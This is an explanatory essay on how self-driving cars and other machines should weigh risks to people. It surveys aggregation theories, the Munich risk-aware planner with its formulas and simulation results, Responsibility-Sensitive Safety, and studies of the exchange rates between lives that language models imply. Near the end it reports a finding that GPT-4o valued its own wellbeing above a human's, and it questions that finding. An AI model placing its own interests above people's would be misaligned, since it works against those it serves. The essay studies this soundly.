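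Even deciding by coin flip is hard to defend when a rescue might fail. In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley describes the principle Taurek seems to use, which is to give everyone the same chance of survival and make that chance as high as possible. Suppose a robot can either save Ana for certain or try to save Ben with a 1 percent chance of success. To equalise their chances, it must go to Ben about 99 times in 100. Each then has about a 1 percent chance of living, which is hard to describe as respect for Ana.

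Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, concedes more to Taurek than most critics do. He agrees that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but says we should save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. His wider theory supports adding up well-being across people. According to *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argued that for a fixed group of people, one distribution of well-being is better than another exactly when its weighted total is greater.

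A programmer could follow Broome by writing a sum that includes a penalty for unfairness, much like the score with *k*. If the penalty is fixed, tossing a coin should score better when the two groups are close enough in size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts this result for groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, even though it rejects Taurek's claim that numbers don't count. Such a penalty seems the most sensible way to account for both fairness and numbers, but the programmer still has to decide how many lives fairness is worth.

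### Saving more people without adding

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding together the harms to different people. He asked what principles nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose that a rescuer can save either Ana alone or Ben and Cleo together. Ana's claim balances Ben's. If the rescuer tosses a coin, Cleo's presence makes no difference to the decision, and she can reasonably object to that. Her claim therefore breaks the tie, and the rescuer should save Ben and Cleo.

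Otsuka and others reject this argument. A common objection is that Cleo's claim decides whom to save only because Ben's has already cancelled Ana's, so the argument in effect combines Ben's and Cleo's claims. A weighted lottery would also take Cleo's claim into account, since her presence would raise her side's chance of rescue from one half to two thirds.

A programmer could implement Scanlon's idea by pairing each person on one side with someone on the other and saving the side with someone left over. But this method works only when the competing claims are equally strong, and a car's risk estimates will almost never be exactly equal. Suppose one action gives Ana a 0.50 chance of dying and the other gives Ben and Cleo 0.49 each. Ana's claim is slightly stronger than either of theirs, so the car protects her and accepts 0.98 expected deaths instead of 0.50.

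The programmer could treat risks within 0.02 of each other as equal. Then 0.50 ties with 0.485, and 0.485 ties with 0.47, but 0.50 doesn't tie with 0.47. With three options, the winner may depend on the order in which the program compares them.

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, mentions another method that doesn't add harms together, called leximin. It compares the worst-off person under each action, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. When all the deaths are certain, it favours saving Ben and Cleo, because the second worst-off person then lives. But with 0.50 against 0.49, it gives the same result as Scanlon's rule.

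### When small harms drop out of the sum

Limited aggregation allows adding only when the harms are close enough in size. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, called his version Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The rule then maximises the total of the relevant claims:

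$$\underset{a}{\arg\max} \sum_{i \in H(a),\; s_i \ge \tau s^*} s_i$$

In this version of the rule, *H(a)* is the group that action *a* would help, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of person *i*'s claim and *s\** is the strongest competing claim. A smaller claim counts only if it is at least a fraction *τ* of *s\**. Enough people facing paraplegia can then outweigh one death, but no number of people with headaches can.

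In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve proposes a test instead of giving a value for *τ*. A claim is relevant if its owner could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, I may use my own medicine to prevent my paralysis even if a stranger will die without it, but I may not use it to avoid a headache.

Many people's judgements fit this pattern. In an online survey of 532 people, most of them philosophers or philosophy students, 64 percent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches never could. Only 4 percent accepted both trade-offs. Voorhoeve cautions that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in the question. He also cites the public outrage after officials in Oregon's health program for the poor produced a 1990 ranking that put tooth capping above treatment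 for fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

When there are more than two options, the rule can oddly let an option that the rescuer would never choose change the choice between the others. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, a rescuer can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger. Losing a finger isn't relevant when compared with death, but it is when compared with paraplegia. With all three options open, the fingers don't count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegias. If saving the one life becomes impossible, the fingers count again, and the rescuer should save the billion people from losing one.

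Voorhoeve replies that ordinary promises work like this. A promise can change what you may do even if you don't keep it. You may decline to give your spare room to a refugee. But if you have promised the room to a friend, taking in the refugee may be the only good enough reason to turn the friend away.

That is a good defence of a person's choice, but it helps less with a consequence engine that tests 30 points on a grid, because where the programmer drew the grid may determine whether a particular rescue is tested. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* removes some of this dependence. In his version, if a life decisively outweighs a finger and a thousand pairs of legs outweigh the life, then the legs decisively outweigh the finger too, whether or not anybody's life is at stake.

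### Adding risk to the rule

Lazar notes that advances in AI have created demand for formal ethical theories that can handle risk. Limited aggregation is difficult to adapt to risk. In his example, one patient, Xavier, has a 99 percent chance of a fatal illness, and a billion people each have a 10 percent chance of a headache. Saving Xavier is worth 1,000,000 and curing a headache is worth 1, but headaches count for nothing if Xavier is ill.

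The usual method is to multiply each value by its probability. Treating Xavier then has an expected value of 990,000. In Lazar's table the headaches either all occur or none do, so there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Xavier is well and a billion people have headaches. Treating the headaches is worth a billion in that case, so its expected value is 1,000,000. The program therefore cures the headaches and leaves Xavier with a 99 percent risk of death, which is the result limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

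A programmer could discount each person's claim by that person's own chance of harm, which philosophers call the ex ante approach. But suppose the program must protect either Xavier, who has a one in two chance of dying, or 100 million other people, who each have a one in ten million chance. Each of the others' claims is too small to be relevant to Xavier's, so the program protects him, preventing 0.5 expected deaths when it could have prevented 10.

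The ex post approach looks at the harms that people would actually suffer in each possible outcome. Steuwer distinguishes several versions. One uses the actual result, which nobody knows when the decision is made. Another discounts the strongest claim by the chance that nobody will be harmed. This version has trouble when risks are linked. Under action B, if the three risks are independent, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one person dies. If all three people live or die together, the chance is only 8 percent, though the expected number of deaths is the same. With risks linked in this way, the claim stays at 8 percent even if three thousand people would die. A program that stores a separate risk for each person has no record of whether those risks are linked.

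Lazar's ex post version counts the claims on both sides in every outcome, but it can give different answers for one trip and for a fleet. It allows a 1 in 100,000 risk to one person's life to spare enough people a headache. If that choice is repeated 100,000 times, there is one expected death against many headaches, so the rule forbids the series even though it allows each choice. This matters for a carmaker because it writes one rule for all the trips. Lazar suggests that a theory of sequences might help, and also explores a hybrid that weighs one person's risk against the expected harm to everyone on the other side.

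Philosophers disagree about whether such cases refute limited aggregation. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argued that it gives unacceptable results when there is risk and more than one decision. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replied that the same conflict arises without risk, and blamed the principles Horton used to connect decisions made at different times. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, also defends limited aggregation. A programmer who wants headaches never to outweigh a death can write that rule when the outcomes are certain, but there is no agreed version yet for the probabilities a car works with.

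### Whether everyone should count the same

None of the rules so far depends on who Ana, Ben and Cleo are. A programmer can change that by multiplying each person's risk by a weight assigned to that person. If Ben and Cleo each have a weight of 1, the lowest-total rule switches from A to B once Ana's weight passes 1.33.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, point out that people who want a car to treat everyone equally may mean that it should disregard personal characteristics or that it should choose at random. A car that disregards characteristics gives each person equal weight, but it can still save five people rather than one.

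The best-known argument for giving people unequal weights is based on age. The philosopher John Harris described a "fair innings", a span of life that everyone should have the chance to reach. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* puts this span at about 70 years when Harris first wrote, and perhaps 80 now. Someone who dies at 30 has missed much of it, while someone who dies at 85 has had all of it. Nearly everyone is young at some point and hopes to grow old, so a rule based on age can treat people equally over their whole lives, which a rule based on sex or race can't.

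The fair innings argument doesn't support counting the years that remain. Someone of 30 may have two and a half times as many years left as someone of 60, but neither has had a fair innings of 70, so on the threshold version their claims are equal. Harris also opposed maximising QALYs, arguing that each person wants the longest and best life available and that justice requires treating those wishes equally. A woman of 85 may want to go on living as much as anyone. The fair innings argument seems stronger for a hospital that has its patients' birth dates than for a car that has to estimate from a camera image whether a pedestrian is 68 or 72.

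Lazar also allows that people may count for less if they are responsible for their own plight or somebody else's. If a man runs across a motorway for a bet, it seems unfair to avoid him by swerving into someone waiting on the pavement. But the child in Santa Monica also ran into the road, and few people would want the car to protect her less because of that. To take fault into account fairly, the car would have to assess each person's age, knowledge and intentions in a fraction of a second.

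Fault also sometimes doesn't settle who should be saved. In an example of Lazar's, Alf has poisoned Billie, Billie has poisoned Celeste and Celeste has poisoned Alf, and there is only one dose of antidote. Alf owes it to Billie, who owes it to Celeste, who owes it to Alf. Lazar proposes drawing lots. The same problem could arise for a program if several drivers had each endangered the next.

Weighting harms differently for different people can look like choosing targets, even when the weights don't depend on who is at fault. In Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), Patrick Lin makes this objection to programming a car to hit one kind of object rather than another. When the choice was between a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without, the poll's participants preferred to leave it to chance.

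Passengers have a different kind of claim, since they are the carmaker's customers. Taurek accepted that a contract could create a special obligation to one person, and a passenger might say that he paid for a car that would protect him. But Taurek was discussing whom to help with a drug, whereas a car that turns towards a pedestrian injures someone who was not a party to the contract. The passenger also chose the trip and benefits from it, while the pedestrian is only exposed to the traffic.

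A better argument for giving passengers extra weight is that it could save lives overall, including pedestrians' lives. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes wide agreement that driverless cars will greatly reduce deaths and injuries. Some of that benefit would be lost if people refused to ride in cars that might sacrifice them. Passengers have some reason to worry about this, because seat belts and airbags lower their harm scores, so a car that minimises total harm will often choose the crash that endangers its own occupants. But the argument justifies only as much extra weight as it takes to get people to ride, and none if they would ride anyway.

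## How a self-driving car can distribute risk

A car driving between a truck and a cyclist distributes risk by its position in the lane. Moving towards the cyclist puts her in more danger, while moving towards the truck endangers the car's passengers. Geisslinger (2024) uses this example in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to show that a car distributes risk even when no crash is close. Carmakers have a commercial reason to make the car keep closer to the cyclist, because the passengers are their customers.

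Geisslinger, working in Munich with Poszler and Lienkamp, built a planner that is meant to share the risk more fairly. It combines several of the rules from the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo in one driving program. They posted their paper in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2023.

### Choosing a path ten times a second

Geisslinger and colleagues divide the planner's work into four steps. The planner first generates many possible paths for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions and speeds, and estimates the risk of each path to every road user it has detected. It then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. Third, it calculates a penalty score for each path in the best level that contains any. Finally, it chooses the path with the lowest score, follows it for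 a tenth of a second and starts again.

This is close to what the consequence engine did with its 30 points around a hole, but the e-puck's simulator predicted a single outcome for each action. The Munich planner uses a neural network to predict where each nearby road user will most likely go and how uncertain that prediction is. It then calculates the chance of a collision as the probability that the road user will be where the car plans to be at the same moment. The planner doesn't yet allow for errors in detecting or locating people.

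A path has a different risk at every moment, and the planner keeps only the highest:

$$R(u) = \max_t\; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

Here *u* is the path, *p* is the probability of a collision at time *t*, and *H* is the harm score if it happens. Adding up the risk at each moment would count the same danger repeatedly, since a car that might hit a cyclist after 1 second or after 1.1 seconds risks only one crash.

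In Geisslinger's prototype, estimating the risks and analyzing who was responsible for them added 145 percent to the computing time for each path. Weighing the risks against one another accounted for only about 0.1 percent of that increase.

### From speed to a harm score

The harm score starts from how abruptly a crash changes a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

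$$\Delta v_A = s\,\frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad s = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

where the *m*'s are the masses, the *v*'s are the speeds before the crash and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root, *s*, is the speed at which the two approach each other. The fraction divides that speed between them, with the larger share going to the lighter one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres a second (about 22 miles an hour) hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 of 10, or about 9.5 metres a second, and the car's by about 0.5.

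A logistic curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1, turns this change into the harm score:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. *H* is the probability that a person's worst injury is at least level 3, "serious", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. A risk of 0.02 in this planner therefore means roughly a 2 percent chance of serious injury.

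In the crash records, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side, only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team made the two sides count equally so that the program would not treat the passenger's side as a better place to hit.

They also left out age, gender and quality of life, and deliberately avoided saying whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their scale implies that a serious injury is as bad as death, since a crash certain to cause either one scores 1. The US Department of Transportation counts a serious injury as only about a tenth of a death. Faster crashes are more likely to cause both serious injury and death, so the score usually ranks them correctly. Near the top of the curve, though, a large rise in the chance of death barely changes the score.

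### A ceiling on risk

The maximum acceptable risk works as a filter. If at least one path stays at or below the ceiling, the car must choose among such paths:

$$U_V = \begin{cases} \{u \in U : R(u) \le R_{\max}\} & \text{if any such path exists} \\ U & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The car chooses a path from *U<sub>V</sub>*, a subset of the available paths *U*. If it has a valid path, its cost formula adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If it has none, the formula counts only risk. The car can therefore accept some danger to a cyclist to get a passenger to their destination sooner, but only if the risk stays below the ceiling.

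Geisslinger tested the filter on a simulated country road, with a slow scooter ahead and trucks coming the other way. Without a risk ceiling, the car overtook, because its cost formula increasingly favoured overtaking the longer it was stuck behind the scooter. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stayed behind, although it had no rule about overtaking. The two-second planning horizon mattered because a planner that looked only one second ahead couldn't assess the manoeuvre properly, and might have started to overtake when a longer horizon would have ruled it out.

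Geisslinger and colleagues don't give a value for the ceiling, but they suggest starting from the safety of human drivers. They note that people will probably demand much more safety from a machine. Speed limits already set such a ceiling implicitly, since lower limits would save lives but slow everybody down.

### Four principles in one formula

The risk part of the cost is a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

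*J<sub>B</sub>* is the average risk to the people involved. *J<sub>E</sub>* is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, the same measure of inequality as in the three-person example. *J<sub>M</sub>* is the worst harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1. *J<sub>R</sub>* is a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger they are in.

The worst-harm term is the planner's version of maximin, but it leaves out probability. In the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo, every collision was fatal, so the worst harm is 1 for both actions and the term gives no reason to prefer either. Maximin applied to their risks favored action B.

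It also changes the decision about the child and the cyclist. Braking carried a 0.9 chance of a harm of 0.1 to the child, and steering a 0.1 chance of a harm of 0.8 to the cyclist. Counting only those two people, and giving each term a weight of 1, the costs are:

| Term | Brake | Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| Difference in risk | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Worst harm, with *γ* = 1 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
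| Total | 0.235 | 0.920 |

The first two terms slightly favour steering, but the third far outweighs them, so the car brakes. If *γ* is 10, the worst-harm cost of steering falls to 0.107 and the car still brakes. If *γ* is 20, it falls to 0.012 and the car steers. Geisslinger describes the exponent as a factor that brings the worst-harm costs into a similar range to the others, but in this example it also determines who is put in danger.

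The deduction for responsibility is

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i, \qquad 0 \le r_i < 1$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s share of responsibility. The planner works out where each road user could go without breaking traffic rules. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the person who left it is responsible. A driver who runs into the car in front is responsible too, and every motor vehicle carries a small amount of responsibility for its weight and speed, however well its driver behaves.

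In the 2022 paper, this part of the formula is flawed because the total risk is divided by the number of people but the deduction isn't. If there are five people and one has a responsibility of 0.5, the formula adds 0.2 times his risk and subtracts 0.5 times his risk. Unless the other terms made up for it, putting him in more danger would improve the car's score. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns of this and divides the deduction by the number of people too, so the weight on the person's risk is 0.1 instead of 0.2 and never drops below zero.

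Even the corrected version would have discounted the risk to a child who ran into the road, as one did in Santa Monica. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the discount might discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of driverless cars in the knowledge that the cars will stop, but it would hardly deter a small child. They also concede that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who is running for his life, a difference the car can't be expected to detect.

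### Results from 2,000 simulated scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenes, some recorded on real roads and others made up to be dangerous. Most of the risks in these scenes were close to zero with any planner, although a press release from their university, TUM (2023), called them critical situations. The team therefore compared the 100 highest risks. A "selfish" planner minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one did not weigh risk at all. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less.

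The team gave the principles equal weights only as an example. For his dissertation, Geisslinger instead used weights from a survey of 247 people: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. He also ran each principle by itself. The table gives the total harm from all the crashes in the 2,000 scenes, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The column for other road users also includes pedestrians and cyclists.

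| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical (all three) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the car's own passengers rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles (the second column minus the third) rose from 3.16 to 4.23. That may still be a good exchange, but the added harm did not fall only on the car's passengers.

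Most of the improvement seems to come from counting other people, rather than from the extra principles. A planner that only minimised average risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical one, and slightly better overall. Equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but left the car much worse off. The worst-harm rule, meant to protect whoever would fare worst, harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. A likely reason is that the rule ignores probability, so it will accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a severe one that would almost never happen.

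These totals come from few crashes. The gap of 0.33 between the ethical and selfish totals is smaller than the harm from one severe injury, and the gap of 1.91 for pedestrians and cyclists is about the harm from two such injuries. A different set of scenes could easily change the ranking of the planners with the closest totals.

The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths, whatever the car did. A driver behind would run into it instead of braking, so slowing down could cause a crash that a real driver would have avoided. This probably explains why lowering the ceiling on risk didn't always reduce harm. Lowering it to one in 100,000 cut the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but lowering it further, to one in a million, raised the total to 12.73. The team couldn't test the responsibility principle because nobody else could avoid a collision.

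According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The first objection is fair when applied to the maximin term, since Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society and not for single manoeuvres. The second is less damaging, because Geisslinger combined the principles knowing that each one gives unacceptable answers by itself, so he needed them to disagree. But when they disagree, the outcome depends on the weights, and he doesn't regard his survey's averages as a social consensus.

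### How the risk looks to other drivers

The Munich planner judges everyone's risk from what the car can predict. Tolksdorf's team, whose simulated car waited at a T-junction once it counted other people's risk, think this leaves out what other drivers can see. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may predict that it has enough room to pull in, but the other driver can't see it and may be about to move over.

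Their planner therefore calculates two risks for every nearby road user. One is the risk to the car, given how uncertain it is about the other person's movements. The second is the risk to that person, given how uncertain he is likely to be about the car's. Tolksdorf and colleagues add each kind up over the planning period:

$$J_e = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o} \gamma_n R_n^{\,e \leftarrow o}, \qquad J_a = \frac{w_R}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{o} \gamma_n R_n^{\,o \leftarrow e}, \qquad J_c = \frac{J_e + J_a}{2}$$

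*N* is the number of other road users, *o* is each of those users, *e* is the car and *n* is the moment in time. The weight *w<sub>R</sub>* balances risk against progress, and *γ<sub>n</sub>* adjusts the importance of different moments. An "egoistic" planner minimises *J<sub>e</sub>*, an "altruistic" planner minimises *J<sub>a</sub>*, and a "collective" planner minimises the average of the two.

Researchers have hardly begun to model how people predict a driverless car's movements, so the team set the uncertainty in those predictions by hand to low, moderate or high. This uncertainty affects two of the three planners, so the team ran each scene seven times. In one merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict its movements, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap farther back when they couldn't.

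The collective planner lost very little progress by taking risk to others into account. At the T-junctions, it and the egoistic planner both covered about 52 metres on average. The altruistic planner covered as little as 46 metres and had the highest overall risk. It put its own car in considerably more danger, without consistently making other people much safer than the collective planner did. Ignoring risk to a car's own passengers therefore seems as poor a design as ignoring risk to everyone else.

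The planner still assumes, quite generously, that the other driver expects the car's planned path on average and is unsure only of the details. A driver who doesn't know the car is in his blind spot has a wrong expectation, which a wider margin of uncertainty can only approximate. The study also measured estimated risk rather than crashes, and again the other vehicles never reacted.

### Whether trolley cases matter for cars

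Neither planner has to choose between two certain deaths, which supports the view that the trolley problem is a poor guide for cars. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that it misdescribes how a car decides. She expects driverless cars to use a partially observable Markov decision process. The program has incomplete information about its situation, so it assigns probabilities to the possibilities. It chooses the action with the best expected long-term reward, observes what happens, updates the probabilities and chooses again. A trolley case, by contrast, has one decision with known results, as Goodall also pointed out.

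A learning program couldn't solve the trolley problem for its designers. Roff points out that somebody must specify which outcome is right before the program can learn to reach it. The program would also need a great deal of practice. One research team let a drone crash more than 11,500 times so that it could learn to navigate, and nobody could train a car on pedestrians that way. Roff would rather examine the goals that engineers give the program, and wider effects such as whether driverless deliveries will reach poor neighbourhoods without grocery stores.

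The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich also objected, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), that a trolley case requires a car with too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose the victim. He recommended studying ordinary driving, where small choices add up because so many cars repeat them.

Patrick Lin, whom Roff discusses, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate a question, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters or whether killing is worse than letting die. Geoff Keeling, in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), also argues that the rarity of such cases does not make them irrelevant. The book by Paulo and Kirchmair that Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico* goes further and holds that the public must decide whom to save, whether or not it wants to.

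The goals Roff wants engineers to examine contain the question that trolley cases isolate, though she is right that a trolley case can't serve as a specification for a driving program. The equality weight in the Munich planner sets how much extra harm to accept so that one person doesn't bear all of it. To explain why he needed that weight, Geisslinger invented a choice between two options. The first gives one person a 50 percent chance of the greatest possible harm, scored as 1, and the second gives each of two people a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. Many people would prefer the second option, even though its total risk is 0.6 and the first option's is 0.5. This is a trolley case with probabilities added, and it seems a reasonable way to test a weight before putting it in a car.

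The trolley also starts out on a track, so turning it looks different from leaving it alone. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), an earlier paper by Geisslinger and others, says that a planner has no such initial setting, because it actively computes every path. If so, nothing in the software makes braking in lane the natural baseline for measuring harm. But road users' expectations may still provide one, since a cyclist in her own lane has good reason to expect oncoming cars to stay in theirs, however their planners work.

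### Fixed safety rules

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed an approach built on such expectations. Its engineers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. The method has no harm scores. It defines when a car is dangerously placed and how it must respond, so that a car that follows the rules will not cause a crash as long as other people behave within stated limits. The rule for following another car sets a minimum distance:

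$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right\}$$

*v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, during which it might be accelerating at a rate *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, *ρ* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must then stay about 40 metres behind. If the designer assumes that the front car will never brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, 32 metres is enough.

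The rule avoids putting a number on harm, but someone still has to judge what risk is acceptable by deciding how unlikely a hard stop must be before the car may ignore it. The formula also has no term for who might be hurt, so a car must keep the same distance from a motorcyclist as from a truck if both travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard.

Other rules require the car to respect right of way without insisting on its own, to be careful where it can't see, and to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. In the case of the child and the cyclist, the last rule, on its most natural reading, would keep the car braking in its lane because steering could cause a second crash, even if the child might die and the cyclist risked only a bruise. The rule about poor visibility seems more useful in Santa Monica. To apply it, an engineer would have to assume how fast a child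 might emerge from behind a parked SUV, and the car would have to slow down before anyone appeared.

An inspector can check such rules more easily than a weighted sum, and other drivers can rely on them. But Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that a car that relies only on responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. A designer could combine the two methods by using fixed rules to exclude reckless paths and then comparing the risks of the rest, much as the Munich planner uses its ceiling.

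### What companies disclose

The Munich planner is open-source, so anyone can read its formulas. Commercial developers disclose less. Geisslinger notes that companies such as Waymo publish reports on their safety concepts, so far largely by choice. From the two speeds that Waymo gave after the Santa Monica crash, the public can tell how hard the car braked, but not what it would have done with a cyclist in the next lane.

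Crash statistics can reveal some of this, but only if they record who was hurt. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner caused only about 2 percent more total harm than the ethical one, but more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Watching the cars wouldn't reveal much, because the two planners usually chose paths that looked almost the same. In a few scenes, however, the positions that different principles favoured for the car two seconds later were more than 15 metres apart. Geisslinger suggests collecting such scenes as tests, which an inspector could run without seeing a company's code.

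## The values language models show when asked to trade lives

Researchers study how a large language model values lives much as an inspector can study a car's priorities, by testing it in chosen scenes instead of reading its code. The model contains no written weight for anybody's life, so they offer it many choices between outcomes and work out from its answers how it ranks them. If the outcomes are people saved from death, the ranking gives an exchange rate between lives, which is the number of lives in one group that the model treats as equal to one life in another.

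The best-known rates at which language models trade lives come from *Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### From single letters to an exchange rate

Each question described two outcomes, A and B, and asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer. The model had to reply with one letter. In the questions about lives, each outcome was that a certain number of people from one country were saved from terminal illness.

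Language models sometimes pick the same letter whatever the options are, so the team asked each question 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. A model that always answers A then scores 50–50, which the team read as indifference, with some evidence. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It always took the money when the team raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they cut it to $1,000.

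The team then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model favours it. Because answers vary from one try to the next, each utility is a bell curve with a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²*. The probability that the model picks outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the gap between the two means into a probability. This is called a Thurstonian model. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84 percent of the time. A program adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

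For the main test, the team used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They fitted the utilities to 8,965 pairs and checked them on pairs they had held back. The utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices, against 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. So GPT-4o's answers follow a fairly consistent order, at least when the questions take this form.

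To get from utilities to exchange rates, the team fitted a logarithmic curve for each group of people:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here *N* is the number of people saved from group *X*, *a<sub>X</sub>* sets how steeply utility rises with that number and *b<sub>X</sub>* sets the height of the curve. On this curve, going from 100 people saved to 1,000 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 10. A rule that added up deaths would count the first change as a hundred times larger.

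The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers at which two groups' curves give the same utility. If *N* people from group *X* match *M* people from group *Y*, and both curves have the same slope *a*, then

$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$$

In this formula, the exchange rate depends heavily on the slope. Suppose the curve for Japan is 0.35 higher than the curve for another country. With a slope of 0.5, one Japanese life equals about two lives from the other country. With a slope of 0.25, it equals about four. A model whose curves rise only slowly as more people are saved will therefore produce extreme exchange rates from a mild preference between countries.

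Nigerian lives rank highest in GPT-4o's rates, followed by those of people from Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the same method, GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked outright.

They also compared the wellbeing of named individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years, and concluded that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the option representing GPT-4o gave the years only to "you". In a later check, the smaller GPT-4o mini put a much lower value on years given to "you" when told that "you" meant an AI assistant. The model may have been answering as if it were a person.

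### Stating who dies

An independent researcher reran the life experiments with the team's published code and changed the wording. In the original, a choice might be between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims, with no mention of what happened to the other group. The researcher added that the 500 Muslims would die under the first option and the 600 Christians would die under the second. The table gives the value of one life from each group implied by GPT-4o's answers, with a Japanese life set at 1 for the countries and an atheist life at 1 for the religions.

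| Group | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the gaps shrank. It took about six American lives to equal one Japanese life under the original wording, and fewer than two once the question mentioned the deaths.

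The researcher suspected that the model had treated the original question as a choice between two pieces of news. News that a person in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is plainly good, since malaria is common there. The same news from the United States is more worrying, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading where it is rare. A person could prefer to hear the first report without thinking that American lives matter less.

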